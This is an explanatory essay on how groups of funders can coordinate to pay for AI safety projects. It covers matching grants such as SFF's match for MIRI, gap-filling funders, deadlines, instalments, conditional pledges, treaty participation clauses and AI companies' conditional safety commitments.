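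The rules also encourage donors to wait, because a gift that arrives between the application and the announcement doesn't count towards the match. SFF expected to announce the 2025 matches by the end of September, so a donor planning to give $100,000 in July could secure up to $100,000 more for the organisation by waiting until October. Assuming a four-year useful life, a three-month delay reduces a gift's value by about 6%, so waiting is worthwhile if the match is genuine. If Tallinn would have paid the same amount anyway, the organisation gains nothing from the delay. SFF runs a separate programme of faster "speculation grants" for groups that can't wait.

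Only money that arrives before the deadline counts toward the match, so a donor with a three-year pledge has a reason to pay more of it in the first year.

An applicant can make its match more effective by excluding its regular donors, which SFF allows, so that their usual gifts don't use up the matching money. It can also choose a low rate. SFF's guidance gives examples from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar raised, and ranks lower rates as having more leverage. Karlan and List's results suggest that a rate of $1 will attract about as much as a higher one, but they didn't test anything below $1. The applicant should also state the terms in dollars, because some researchers use "2:1" to mean that the match adds $2 to each $1 donated, and others use it to mean that the match adds $1 to each $2.

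#### The MIRI appeal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, used one of these matches in late 2025. It set a goal of $6m, and SFF would match the first $1.6m one for one until 31 December (MIRI 2025). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1.8m, which secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4m. Gifts came slowly at first and picked up sharply in the last few days.

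MIRI says many donors gave at the end to secure the match. That may well be true, but many American donors also give at the end of December for tax reasons. This was MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019, so there is no recent year to compare it with. The match scores 1.1 if nobody would have given without it, and a little under 0.4 if donors would have given $1.2m anyway.

SFF could measure this at little cost by randomly assigning applicants willing to accept a match to receive either a match or an ordinary grant of the same size. It could then compare how much each group raises elsewhere. Until then, before an organisation announces a match, it can at least ask its main donors how much they plan to give and keep the answers.

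#### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving occasionally offers formal one-for-one matches to help grantees find other donors. It invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about these matches. More often, the match is implicit and arises because grantees limit how much money they accept from a single source.

If an organisation takes at most a share s of its budget from one funder, each outside dollar makes room for s/(1 − s) dollars from that funder. This implicit match is $1 if the limit is one half and 50 cents if it is one third. The outside dollar brings in this extra money only if the large funder is already at the limit and wants to give more.

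A limit of this kind can also turn a lead gift into matching money. Suppose the testing facility accepts no more than half its money from Coefficient Giving, which offers $25m at the start. If the other funders have given only $10m, the facility can keep only $10m of the offer. The gift then works as a one-for-one match, and the round loses the advantage of a large total in its first weeks. The facility could avoid this by applying the limit to its final budget and returning any excess if the others don't pay.

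Anthropic matches the shares that its employees pledge to charity, at three to one for early employees, but only for organisations with US charitable status. The match increases the money that may eventually reach AI safety, but it gives employees no reason to choose one charity over another or to choose quickly. A fundraiser hoping for that money needs to offer a separate reason to give now.

### When a large funder fills every gap

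A funder that tops up whatever is missing does the opposite of matching. Suppose an organisation needs $10m, and outside donors are deciding whether to give $4m or $5m.

| The large funder's policy | It pays if others give $4m | It pays if others give $5m | What the outside donors' extra $1m adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the remaining gap | $6m | $5m | nothing |
| Fill half the remaining gap | $3m | $2.5m | $0.5m |
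| Give a fixed $5m | $5m | $5m | $1m |
| Match one for one | $4m | $5m | $2m |

Under the first policy, an outside donor's $1m gift does not increase the organisation's total funding, because the large funder gives $1m less and spends it on its next-best grant instead. A donor with the same priorities as the large funder may not mind, but one that gives because it disagrees with the large funder will mind a great deal. The large funder also loses the donor's independent judgement, which it might have wanted.

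The habit also encourages everyone to wait. If outside donors know that a foundation reviews its grantees' budgets each December and pays for whatever is missing, they can wait until then to see whether their money is needed. The foundation sees few other donors and concludes that it has to pay. In 2014 GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, called the basic problem the "giver's dilemma", in which two donors would each fill the same gap, but each would rather learn the other's plans first and spend its own money elsewhere.

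Refusing to fill gaps can also do harm, because good organisations may run short of money while donors work out who should pay. A fixed gift is a reasonable compromise for most projects. The foundation announces early how much it will give and that it won't add more, so outside donors know that their money will increase the budget. The gift should be large enough for the organisation to operate at a smaller size if other donors don't give.

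Outside donors will believe this only if the foundation keeps to it when an organisation it likes is struggling. It helps if the organisation has a limit too, since one that can't take more than half its budget from a single source can't accept a rescue. The foundation can also say which funding gaps it is leaving open. After its 2025 round, SFF (2025) published recommendations beyond the amount Tallinn was giving, so that other donors could see where more money would be useful. If Tallinn later filled those gaps himself, donors reading the next list would have good reason to wait.

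## Choosing deadlines and instalments

A foundation that fills its grantees' budget gaps every December gives other donors a date to wait for. Organisers also set dates when they choose when a round closes and whether funders pay everything at once or in instalments.

### How a last date changes the waiting

Suppose the testing facility costs only $12m and is worth $16m to each of the five funders. Any of them would pay the whole bill rather than lose the facility, but each waits in the hope that another will pay first, so they are in a war of attrition. The organiser announces that the team will take other jobs on 1 June unless somebody has paid. Waiting past that date gains a funder nothing, so a funder that expects nobody else to pay will pay by 31 May.

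But each funder may still expect another to pay. A funder that pays gains $4m for certain, while one that refuses gains $16m if somebody else pays and nothing otherwise. If five identical funders face this choice on the last day, paying and refusing are equally good for each when there is a 25% chance that at least one of the other four pays. Each then has about a 7% chance of paying, and there is a 70% chance that nobody pays. With two funders, the chance that nobody pays is 56%. A deadline ends the wait but may leave the project unfunded, so the organiser should try to settle who will pay before announcing it.

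In other waiting games, someone eventually has to contribute. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) models two parties who face a time limit. If neither has volunteered by then, a random draw decides which of them must contribute. Similarly, a manager may assign an unwanted task when nobody volunteers.

In the earlier example, a $10m tool is worth $4m a year to each of two funders, leaving interest aside. Volunteering costs a funder $10m, while the draw costs each funder $5m on average, so a funder gains by waiting if the draw is less than 15 months away. With a one-year limit, both funders wait the full year, and each loses $4m from the delay and an average of $5m from the draw. That $9m total is only slightly less than the $10m each would lose, on average, with no limit. A limit of more than 15 months brings no improvement.

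An immediate draw minimises delay, but it may pick a party that would find the work very expensive. Morath finds that an intermediate time limit can be better when costs differ, because it gives a low-cost party time to volunteer.

He also finds that a short limit can give a party a reason not to learn its own costs, even if the information is free. If everyone can see that one funder hasn't looked into the project, the others expect it to wait for the draw. A rival that knows its own costs are low may then volunteer immediately. An organiser can weaken this tactic by giving every funder the same detailed cost estimate.

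A foundation that reliably fills funding gaps each December has a similar effect to drawing lots among AI funders, which nobody can do. If waiting costs a funder $4m a year, saving the full $10m would justify waiting up to two and a half years for the foundation to pay.

For the $50m facility, a deadline can also push pledges to the last day. If building starts in June however early the pledges arrive, a funder gains nothing by pledging in March. The organiser could instead start building as soon as pledges reach the target. Each month saved is then worth about $0.33m to each funder, far less than the $10m a funder might save if the others covered its share. A bonus limited to early pledges gives funders a stronger reason to pledge early.

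#### When fundraisers hide their successes

Deadlines also affect the people raising the money. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models two partners in a joint project, such as entrepreneurs looking for investors, who can each hide their own successes. When the deadline is far away, both make little effort because each hopes the other will succeed first. If one does succeed, that partner announces it and the project starts. Near the deadline, both work hard, but a partner who succeeds hides it so that the other will keep trying, and the project starts only on the last day.

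For example, two research institutes are raising money together, and one has secured a grant. The other has a 60% chance of securing a second grant before the deadline, and that grant would be worth $5m to each institute. Delay costs each of them $0.5m a month. The second grant has an expected value of $3m to the successful institute, equal to the cost of six months' delay, so it would keep quiet about its own grant for up to six months.

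Campbell and colleagues find that one finite deadline is best for the partners. It leaves enough time for productive work without too much needless waiting. Extending the deadline can reduce what the partners achieve, because they become more likely to start early with a single success.

Their result depends on each success being worth less than the one before. That may be true of a research fund, which supports its best projects first. But with a threshold good, an early pledge makes later ones more valuable by bringing the target closer, so fundraisers have good reason to announce early pledges.

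### Deadlines in real appeals

Field experiments with ordinary donors give little evidence that deadlines bring in more gifts. For *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, Damgaard and Gravert (2014) sent about 62,000 emails and text messages to past donors of a Danish charity. An anonymous donor would add a small fixed sum for each person who gave before the deadline. Email recipients had 3, 10 or 34 days to give, and text recipients had 2, 3 or 34.

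Deadline length had no significant effect on the share of people who gave. About 0.4% of email recipients and 3.9% of text recipients donated, most of them within two or three days. Damgaard and Gravert call this a "now or never" effect.

Aarhus University summarised the study under a more striking headline, *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*. Email donors with the longest deadline gave an average of 417 kroner, compared with 169 for those with the shortest, but only nine people in the longest-deadline group gave anything.

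A reminder had a clearer effect. Two groups of similar size had ten days to respond, and one was due to get a reminder email three days before the deadline. That group had 46 donors, including some who gave before the reminder went out, and the other had 30. But the reminder also made people about 75% more likely to leave the mailing list. Among text recipients, about 3% of those with a short deadline unsubscribed, twice the share among those given 34 days.

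In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand, offering to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute survey. People were most likely to complete it when they had no deadline.

| Deadline | Share who responded | Responses in the first three days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 6.6% | 34 |
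| One month | 5.5% | 21 |
| None | 8.3% | 41 |

Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline makes people feel they can put off responding, and some then forget. The difference between one week and one month is only 11 responses and could easily be chance, but the difference between one month and no deadline is harder to dismiss. The pattern can be very different when respondents earn the money themselves. Knowles and colleagues describe an earlier study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which students could earn $5 by returning a questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline.

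A foundation can't approve $10m within three days of receiving an email, and it is less likely than a household to forget the request. But a grantmaker with a long queue may put aside a proposal that isn't due for six months. The organiser should ask each funder how long its approval takes and set the deadline shortly after the slowest funder can decide. Each additional month costs the five funders about $1.7m in total.

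### Deadlines that nobody believes

Suppose the $50m round closes on 1 June with $45m in pledges. If the organiser cancels the project, the group gets nothing. If it allows another three months and the last $5m arrives, the group loses $5m to the delay but still gains $25m. Everyone would prefer the extension, and every funder knows this in May, so the original deadline gives a funder that is holding back little reason to pledge on time.

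Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang describe a similar problem in *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams* (2013). A manager who can't commit to a project's requirements far in advance has a reason to extend the project as it progresses. The model concerns the amount of work, not the closing date, but in both cases the person who announced a plan at the start may later want to change it.

A deadline is more believable if the organiser can't move it. For example, a supplier's quote might expire on 1 June, after which the facility costs $54m. A landlord might offer the building to someone else, or a government might close its consultation on testing rules. An independent body that holds the pledges can enforce the date as well as the target. A platform that runs dozens of rounds also has a reason to keep to its dates, because one extension would make all its later deadlines less believable.

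An organiser with no such constraint could give the date as a target instead of threatening to cancel. Funders who see one false deadline will pay less attention to the next, even if it is real.

### Why small instalments limit losses

A funder may accept the date but still fear paying $10m before the others pay. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) quotes a remedy that the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960. If two parties would each give $1m to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. Dividing the money into small contributions lets each "try the other's good faith for a small price".

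The five funders could pay for the $50m facility in five rounds, with each funder paying $2m per round. Suppose they all pay at the same time in each round, nobody gets a refund, and the facility is worth nothing until it is complete. They agree to stop paying if anyone misses a payment.

| Round | Total after the round | What each funder still owes before paying | Gain from finishing, ignoring past payments | Chance that the others pay needed to justify the instalment |
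|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $10m | $6m | 25% |
| 2 | $20m | $8m | $8m | 20% |
| 3 | $30m | $6m | $10m | 17% |
| 4 | $40m | $4m | $12m | 14% |
| 5 | $50m | $2m | $14m | 13% |

In the first round, a funder gains $6m if the others pay and loses $2m if they don't, so paying is worthwhile only if there is at least a 25% chance that they will. With a single payment of $10m and no refund, the chance would have to be at least 62.5%. The percentages in the table assume that if all the funders pay in the current round, they will all go on to finish the project.

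Instalments can help even if funders are unsure in every round whether the others will pay. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance in each of five rounds that all the others will pay, which gives a 59% chance of completing all five. If it pays $10m at the start, it expects to lose about $0.6m. If it pays in instalments and can stop when the others do, it expects to gain about $1.3m.

A funder can still lose the full $10m if the others fail to pay in round five. But a failure that late is less likely, because every funder has more to gain from finishing.

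The same fact makes late free-riding more tempting. If one funder refuses to pay its final $2m, the other four can complete the facility for an extra $0.5m each. Each would rather pay that than lose a $16m benefit, so their threat to stop is not believable. Instalments reduce the fear of paying alone, but they don't stop a funder from leaving the last part of the bill to others.

### When gradual giving fails

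*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) showed that this kind of free-riding can prevent a worthwhile project from being finished. In its model, two partners take turns to contribute, can't commit to future payments, and never get their money back.

A simplified version with two funders shows why. Each values the $50m facility at $30m, and each turn of delay reduces that value by 10%. If only $3m is missing, the funder whose turn it is will pay, because waiting for the other to pay would lose it $3m of value. One turn earlier, the other funder will pay up to $5.1m to bring the gap down to $3m, because if it passes, the facility opens later and it has to make the final payment itself.

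The largest payments the funders will make, listed backwards from the last one, are $3m, $5.1m, $4.2m, $3.4m and so on. However many turns they take, these payments never add up to more than $30m, the value of the facility to one funder. So neither will start paying towards a $50m facility, even though it is worth $60m to them together.

Admati and Perry also studied a version in which the partners pay only if their commitments cover the full cost, and found that it avoids this inefficiency. An organiser that can hold the money until it has raised $50m should therefore do so, and offer refunds if it falls short. Instalments are more useful when spending has to start earlier or the project needs money for years afterwards.

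In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews (2000) model funders who can all contribute in every round and who see only the group's total. They find that funders with similar preferences can essentially complete the project in equilibrium if they have enough time and patience. But in many cases there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

Duffy and colleagues explain this with a small game in which three players each have six chips, worth 10 cents apiece. Every chip put in a shared account pays each player 5 cents. Once the account holds 12 chips, the project is complete and each player gets 70 cents in total. If there is only one round, no player would give more than two chips to complete the project. The group could therefore raise at most six chips, which is too few, so nobody gives any.

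With four rounds, each player can give one chip a round as long as everyone else does. A player who keeps to this plan ends with 90 cents, compared with 70 cents for one who stops in the first round, 75 in the second, 80 in the third or 85 in the fourth. Spreading the payments over four rounds therefore creates an equilibrium that a single round doesn't have.

The two models reach different results partly because of when people contribute. In Admati and Perry's game, partners take turns, and each can leave the next payment to the other. In Marx and Matthews's, several players can make small payments at the same time, and everyone can stop contributing after someone misses a payment. Marx and Matthews's result also depends on a *completion benefit*, an extra gain when the project reaches its target. Without it, each player would do better to withhold the last payment. Players would foresee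 this and withhold the payment before it too, and so on back to the first.

The facility has a large completion benefit because it can't test anything until it opens. Most research funds don't have one, so this theory gives little reason to expect instalments to help them raise more. *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* models groups whose members don't cooperate, and finds that they give up some large projects worth completing and take too long over the ones they finish.

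*Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) suggests that a promise to pay the final instalment strengthens the position of the party that makes it, so the promise is less generous than it looks. If one funder will pay only the last $10m, the others must first risk $40m. The organiser should ask that funder to pay part of its share earlier.

### Instalments in the laboratory

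Duffy and colleagues tested their chip game with students and found that groups gave more over four rounds than in one. Groups still gave more over four rounds when the researchers either removed the completion benefit or hid what the rest of the group had given. Schelling's explanation depends on people seeing whether others keep their word, so it can't easily account for this result. Some students may simply have given a little more each time they had the chance.

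The evidence on completion benefits is mixed. Duffy and colleagues' groups gave more without one. But according to the abstract of a 2018 paper listed in Millersville University's *Dissemination of Student Publications*, completion benefits are crucial to finishing a project, more so than raising the value of each contribution. A cautious organiser should make sure that finishing brings a clear benefit.

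*The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Christian Hilbe and colleagues, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how strategies spread in the collective-risk game, in which players must reach a target to avoid the risk of a loss. In the model, having several rounds helped most when the risk was intermediate. At low risk, contributing wasn't worthwhile however many rounds there were.

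Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment in which some groups didn't know which round would be the last. These players gave more at the start, and their later contributions depended more on what others had given. They also shared the cost less equally, and groups seemed less likely to succeed when the final round was very uncertain.

An organiser could create this uncertainty by closing the round on a random day within a 13-week period. A funder whose $10m was pivotal would then risk losing its $6m gain by waiting, with an expected loss of about $0.5m in the first week. But the random date might also end a round that was about to succeed. AI funders are already uncertain about how long a project will stay useful, so the organiser has little reason to add more uncertainty.

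#### Spacing the payments

Instalments can be expensive if building has to wait for the last one. Five quarterly payments take a year to arrive, and if that delays the facility's opening by a year, the group loses $20m. With monthly payments, the delay is four months and the loss is about $6.7m. The organiser can avoid most of this loss by timing each payment to cover work that needs doing anyway.

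The first instalment should be small because funders know least about one another when they pay it. A funder needs a 25% chance that the others will pay to justify a first instalment of $2m, but only a 14% chance to justify one of $1m.

A lead donor can also spread its money over the round. *Aiming for the Goal* (Deb, Oery and Williams) models a crowdfunding campaign in which a donor cares about the project and other backers want a private reward. The donor's contributions over time show how much it values the project and encourage the others to join. A foundation with $20m for the facility might therefore give $10m at the start and hold back $10m to add if pledges slow. This works only if other funders don't learn to wait for the second gift.

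### Promising now and paying later

Some funders are willing to commit before they are ready to pay. The Decision Lab's *Hyperbolic discounting and charitable donations* describes two field experiments in which a charity asked donors to increase their gifts immediately, in one month or in two months. Donors agreed more readily when the increase was delayed. The economist Anna Breman, who studied this approach, called it "Give More Tomorrow".

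Household donors may agree to a deferred payment because a future cost feels less painful. A foundation is more likely to have a practical reason, such as having already spent this year's budget. A donor with newly listed shares may have to wait months before selling them. Deferring a $10m payment by a year also saves the funder about $0.5m at a 5% discount rate.

The facility needs those promises to be reliable. If each of five funders has an independent 10% chance of backing out, the chance that all five pay is 59%. James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia found in *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021) that thanking people who made revocable pledges made them less likely to back out. A $10m commitment also needs a signed agreement. If the agreements are binding, another foundation could lend the organiser money to start work before the payments arrive.

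### Choosing a calendar

The best calendar depends on why the money is late and whether the organiser has to spend it before the round is complete.

| Situation | Deadline | Instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of several funders could pay, and each is waiting for another | Yes, once they have discussed who should pay | No |
| Funders doubt one another, and the organiser can hold their money | Yes, with refunds | No |
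| Funders doubt one another, and work must start before all the money arrives | One for each payment | Yes, starting small |
| Funders want evidence that the team can deliver | The date of the first result | Yes, one payment per result |
| Funders are willing to give but don't have the money yet | A date for signing | Only if the money will arrive in parts |
| A research fund has no minimum size | A short one, or none | Little reason to use them |

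For the $50m facility, the organiser might use both a deadline and instalments. It could ask all five funders to sign $10m agreements by 1 June, when the supplier's quote expires. Each would then pay $1m on signing, $2m when engineers approve the design, $3m when the computers arrive and $4m when the facility is ready to open. If the engineers reject the design, each funder loses $1m and keeps the other $9m.

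## Writing pledges that depend on what others do

Five identical $10m agreements suit funders that accept the same share and the same risk, but funders in many groups differ. One may give $15m once some others commit, while another will add $5m only if the rest of the money is certain. A *conditional pledge* lets each funder state what it will give and how much the others must give for the promise to hold. An assurance contract is the special case in which every pledge depends on the total reaching the target.

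### Clearing a set of pledges

Suppose the organiser of the $50m testing facility receives these five pledges.

| Funder | Pledge | The others must give at least | The others give, if all five pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15m | $10m | $35m |
| B | $12m | $15m | $38m |
| C | $10m | $25m | $40m |
| D | $8m | $30m | $42m |
| E | $5m | $45m | $45m |

If each funder waits for the others to pay first, nobody starts, because even A needs to see $10m. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities*, describe the same problem when two donors each offer to match the other, since it isn't clear what either of them owes. They propose *clearing*, in which donors send their offers to a central body that works out payments that satisfy all the conditions at once.

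For a single project, the organiser can clear the pledges by hand:

1. Assume that every pledge is active.
2. For each funder, add up what the others would give.
3. Strike every pledge whose condition fails.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining pledges until no condition fails.

Here every condition holds on the first pass, so the five funders pay $50m. The order in which pledges are struck doesn't affect the result, because striking one can only lower the amount the other funders see, so a condition that has failed can't be met later. For the same reason, the procedure finds the largest total the conditions allow.

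Conditional pledges break down if a funder promises to give only when others give too little. If two funders each pledge $12m unless the other pays, the pledges don't determine which of them pays, and the contract preserves the war of attrition in which each waits for the other. The organiser should refuse pledges of this kind.

A small change in wording can stop a round early. If E asks for $50m from the others instead of $45m, its condition fails and the round stops at $45m. E may have meant a total of $50m including its own gift, which is the same condition as before. The pledge form should therefore specify whether the figure includes the funder's own money.

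At $45m, the conditions in A, B, C and D's pledges are still met. Read literally, the pledges now oblige them to pay for a facility that the organiser can't build. Each pledge therefore needs a second condition, that the total covers the cost. The organiser can then ask for the missing $5m before the pledges lapse. If the facility is worth $16m to each funder, either C or D could pay the missing $5m alone and still spend less in total than the facility is worth to it.

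#### Which funders hold the round together

One withdrawal can bring down several pledges. The table starts from the original five and leaves aside the rule about covering the cost.

| Funder that withdraws | Pledges that then fail, in order | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| A | E, D, C, B | nothing |
| B | E, D, C, A | nothing |
| C | E, D | $27m |
| D | E | $37m |
| E | none | $45m |

The organiser should spend most of its time on A and B, even though E's condition is demanding. A could start the round by giving its $15m unconditionally. That would meet B's condition, and B's $12m would bring in C, then D, then E. But A would lose $15m if B changed its mind, and clearing raises the same $50m without anyone having to go first.

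A funder may ask for more than it needs, to put pressure on the others. E's original condition does this well, because E drops out if any other funder cuts its pledge by $1m. But when a condition leaves no slack, the round fails even if one funder has only a small budget cut.

#### Offers that cover several projects

Donors may want to link projects. A company might pay for the testing facility if the facility and a separate research fund together receive enough money. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that working out which of these pledges can take effect together is computationally very hard in general, even when each donor pays a fixed amount once its condition is met. The difficulty grows with the number of donors and projects. It matters little for five funders, because five yes-or-no pledges have only 32 combinations and a spreadsheet can check them all.

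Clearing also doesn't make funders honest about what they would pay. Conitzer and Sandholm show that no mechanism can guarantee an efficient result, even with one charity and very simple offers, because donors can gain by misstating that amount. A might offer $11m, for example, hoping somebody else will contribute the other $4m.

### Conditional pledges without a funding target

Conditional pledges can also help a research fund that has no natural target. In the earlier example of the AI Safety Fund, each of eight supporters gained 25 cents for every dollar that went to research, so none would give alone. Suppose each offers $50,000 if all seven others do the same. Together they raise $400,000, which is worth $100,000 to each, for a net gain of $50,000 each. If any supporter refuses, none of the pledges take effect and that supporter gains nothing.

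The threat to cancel isn't completely believable. If one supporter refuses, the other seven could still raise $350,000 and gain $37,500 each, so they have a reason to lower their conditions and carry on without the refuser, who would then gain $87,500.

### What happened in the laboratory

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested a game much like this. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, everyone had ten points to keep or contribute, and each contribution gave every member six points. In some groups, students simply chose whether to contribute. In the others, each student named how many others had to contribute before he or she would. A computer then found the largest set of contributors whose conditions were all met.

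In one version, every student gained equally from the contributions and knew it. In the other, each student had a 20% chance of gaining nothing and knew only their own situation. The table leaves out the students who gained nothing.

| What students knew | Contributed in the last ten rounds, ordinary choice | Contributed in the last ten rounds, conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's gains | 60% | 93% |
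| Only their own gains | 53% | 81% |

In the early rounds, the groups with conditional pledges contributed about as much as the others. Over time, their contributions held steady or rose, while contributions in the other groups declined.

The rules don't guarantee this result, since there are also equilibria in which nobody contributes or only two or three people do. Reischmann attributes the result to players being able to make more ambitious offers at no risk. If three of the five people are contributing, the other two can each offer to contribute only if all four others do. Either offer alone changes nothing, but together they lead everyone to contribute.

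A group can also settle with four contributors and one free-rider. If each of the four requires three others to contribute, then when one leaves, the other three stop contributing too, so none wants to leave. The fifth benefits without contributing. Of the 20 groups using conditional pledges, 14 settled on a stable result. In all 14, at least as many people contributed as the theory predicts, so at most one person who stood to gain was free-riding.

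*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) presents the theory together with an experiment in which contributions were again significantly higher. The results were weaker when people could choose how much to give. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), each player could submit two offers of the form "I will give x if the total is at least y". When players knew one another's gains, almost 80% of the outcomes were efficient, meaning that no change could have helped one player without hurting another. When they didn't, conditional pledges raised no more than ordinary giving.

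That second case is closer to AI funding, although the organiser can share each funder's reasons for wanting the facility before asking for pledges.

*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) explains that one offer protects the deal a player already has and the other proposes a better deal. A second offer could rescue the round that stopped at $45m. D could keep its offer of $8m and add an offer to pay $13m if the others give at least $37m. A, B and C already meet that condition, so the four of them would raise $50m. That would also satisfy E's stricter condition, so E would contribute too, bringing the total to $55m and leaving $5m for running costs.

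Oechssler warns that players may take a long time to reach an efficient result. An organiser could shorten the process by running a trial clearing each week and telling funders the total. Only the last clearing would be binding. Ten weekly trials would cost the five funders almost $4m in lost use of the facility, so two or three trials with phone calls between them are probably better.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Oechssler helped run an appeal for Ukraine in which people chose how many euros to promise, and each promise took effect only if at least that many people promised that amount or more. For example, a promise of €100 required at least 100 people to promise €100 or more. The appeal raised more than €60,000, but it had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much an ordinary appeal would have raised.

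### Negotiating one number instead of five

A group can agree on one rule for everyone instead of exchanging separate conditions. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three ways of negotiating in groups of four people who had different budgets and gained different amounts from a shared project. Anyone could decline to take part, and those who joined had three minutes to make proposals.

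In the first version, each person made a separate promise, as countries did in the Paris climate agreement. In the second, the group negotiated a list of what each person would give, and everyone had to accept it. In the third, each person proposed a minimum contribution for everybody, and the lowest proposal became the required minimum.

| What the group negotiated | Amount given when promises were binding | Amount given when they weren't |
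|---|---|---|
| Separate promises | 45% | 34% |
| A full list of contributions | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The percentages are shares of the amount that would have been best for the group. The common minimum works like a conditional pledge, because a person who proposes a higher figure pays it only if everyone else in the agreement does too.

Groups that negotiated a full list reached agreement only 43% of the time. When they did agree, they committed to 87% of the best amount, so the difficulty was choosing among many possible lists. More time might not have helped, since most participants said afterwards that they hadn't needed it. When all four people in a group had the same budgets and gains, an equal split was the obvious list, and the advantage of the common minimum disappeared.

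For the testing facility, a mixed group of companies and foundations could use one rule that allows for their differences, such as each giving the same percentage of its annual AI safety budget. But the least willing participant would then set the rate. If four funders with equal budgets propose 2% and the fifth proposes 0.2%, all five pay 0.2%. The four would raise eight times as much by paying 2% without the fifth. Schmidt and Ockenfels see the same danger in a worldwide climate agreement and suggest starting with a smaller club of major economies.

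### Treaties that wait for enough members

Governments have long used conditional commitments. Many treaties have a *minimum-participation clause*, which means the treaty binds nobody until enough countries ratify it. Three environmental treaties show how much the wait can vary.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time from adoption to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals | 15 months |
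| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55 countries, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 7 years and 2 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 55 countries with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months |

The clause alone can't explain Kyoto's delay, because Paris had almost the same one and took effect sooner. Kyoto set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, while Paris let each country choose its own target. However, Schmidt and Ockenfels note that the Paris targets fall well short of the agreement's goal. Kyoto's clause kept countries from being bound before enough others had joined, but it gave no protection after the treaty took effect. Some countries later withdrew, and others missed their targets.

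Kyoto stalled because it could not take effect without Russia. The United States produced about 36% of the relevant emissions and Russia about 17%, so after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries could reach the 55% threshold only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

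A pivotal funder can likewise ask for something in return for paying. A lower threshold can prevent this. A threshold of 40% would have let Kyoto take effect without either Russia or the United States, and the organiser of a standards body could require any four of the six leading developers to join, so that no single company can hold up the rest. A $50m facility can't lower its threshold in this way if its funders can barely raise $50m between them.

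A participation clause also gives nobody a reason to hurry. Oechssler compares conditional pledges to the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among US states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote. Each state passes its own law, which takes effect only when the participating states together have a majority of the electors. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and the compact was still short of a majority in 2025. States can join without risk, but they also lose nothing by waiting. An organiser should therefore give every conditional pledge an expiry date.

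### Caps and promises to buy

A government can also make the size of its gift depend on what others give. The United States made such an offer in the early years of the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Conitzer and Sandholm wrote in 2004 that the United States had authorised up to $1bn on condition that its money made up no more than a third of the total.

Others therefore had to give $2bn to release the full $1bn, with each dollar they gave releasing 50 cents. If they had given only $1.2bn, the United States could still have paid $600m. Because the offer shrinks when others give less, it can't collapse as the facility's pledges did when A withdrew. This kind of offer suits a fund that can use any amount. It doesn't bring money in sooner unless the unclaimed part expires, because a dollar given next year releases the same 50 cents.

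In an *advance market commitment*, funders promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist or is still in short supply. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5bn for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers had to meet a set standard and supply poor countries for years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received an extra payment that raised the price of early doses to $7.

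The promise became a set of legal agreements two years later, in 2009, and the first vaccines under the scheme reached countries in 2010. The scheme is weak evidence that such promises speed up research, because the first suppliers already had their vaccines in late development when the donors made their offer. It does show that six funders can agree on a large commitment without paying first, if they can describe exactly what they want.

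AI funders could promise $10m each for a set of tests that meets a published specification. This would protect them from paying for poor work. If no team would start for less than $50m, the funders would still need to make their pledges conditional on one another. A small research team would also need a loan or a grant to cover its costs until it delivered the tests.

### Conditions in AI companies' promises

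AI companies have made conditional promises about their own conduct, but mostly in terms that don't let anyone determine whether the conditions have been met. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a safety-minded project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger, but OpenAI would have to judge both that chance and the rival's values.

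Other conditions allow a company to do less. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reserved a similar option in its October 2024 safety policy. In effect, each company promised to keep certain safeguards as long as its rivals did. One company's lapse could then release a second from its promise, and the second's lapse could release a third, much as E's withdrawal followed D's. Clear public definitions of "comparable safeguards" would make it harder to start such a chain by mistake.

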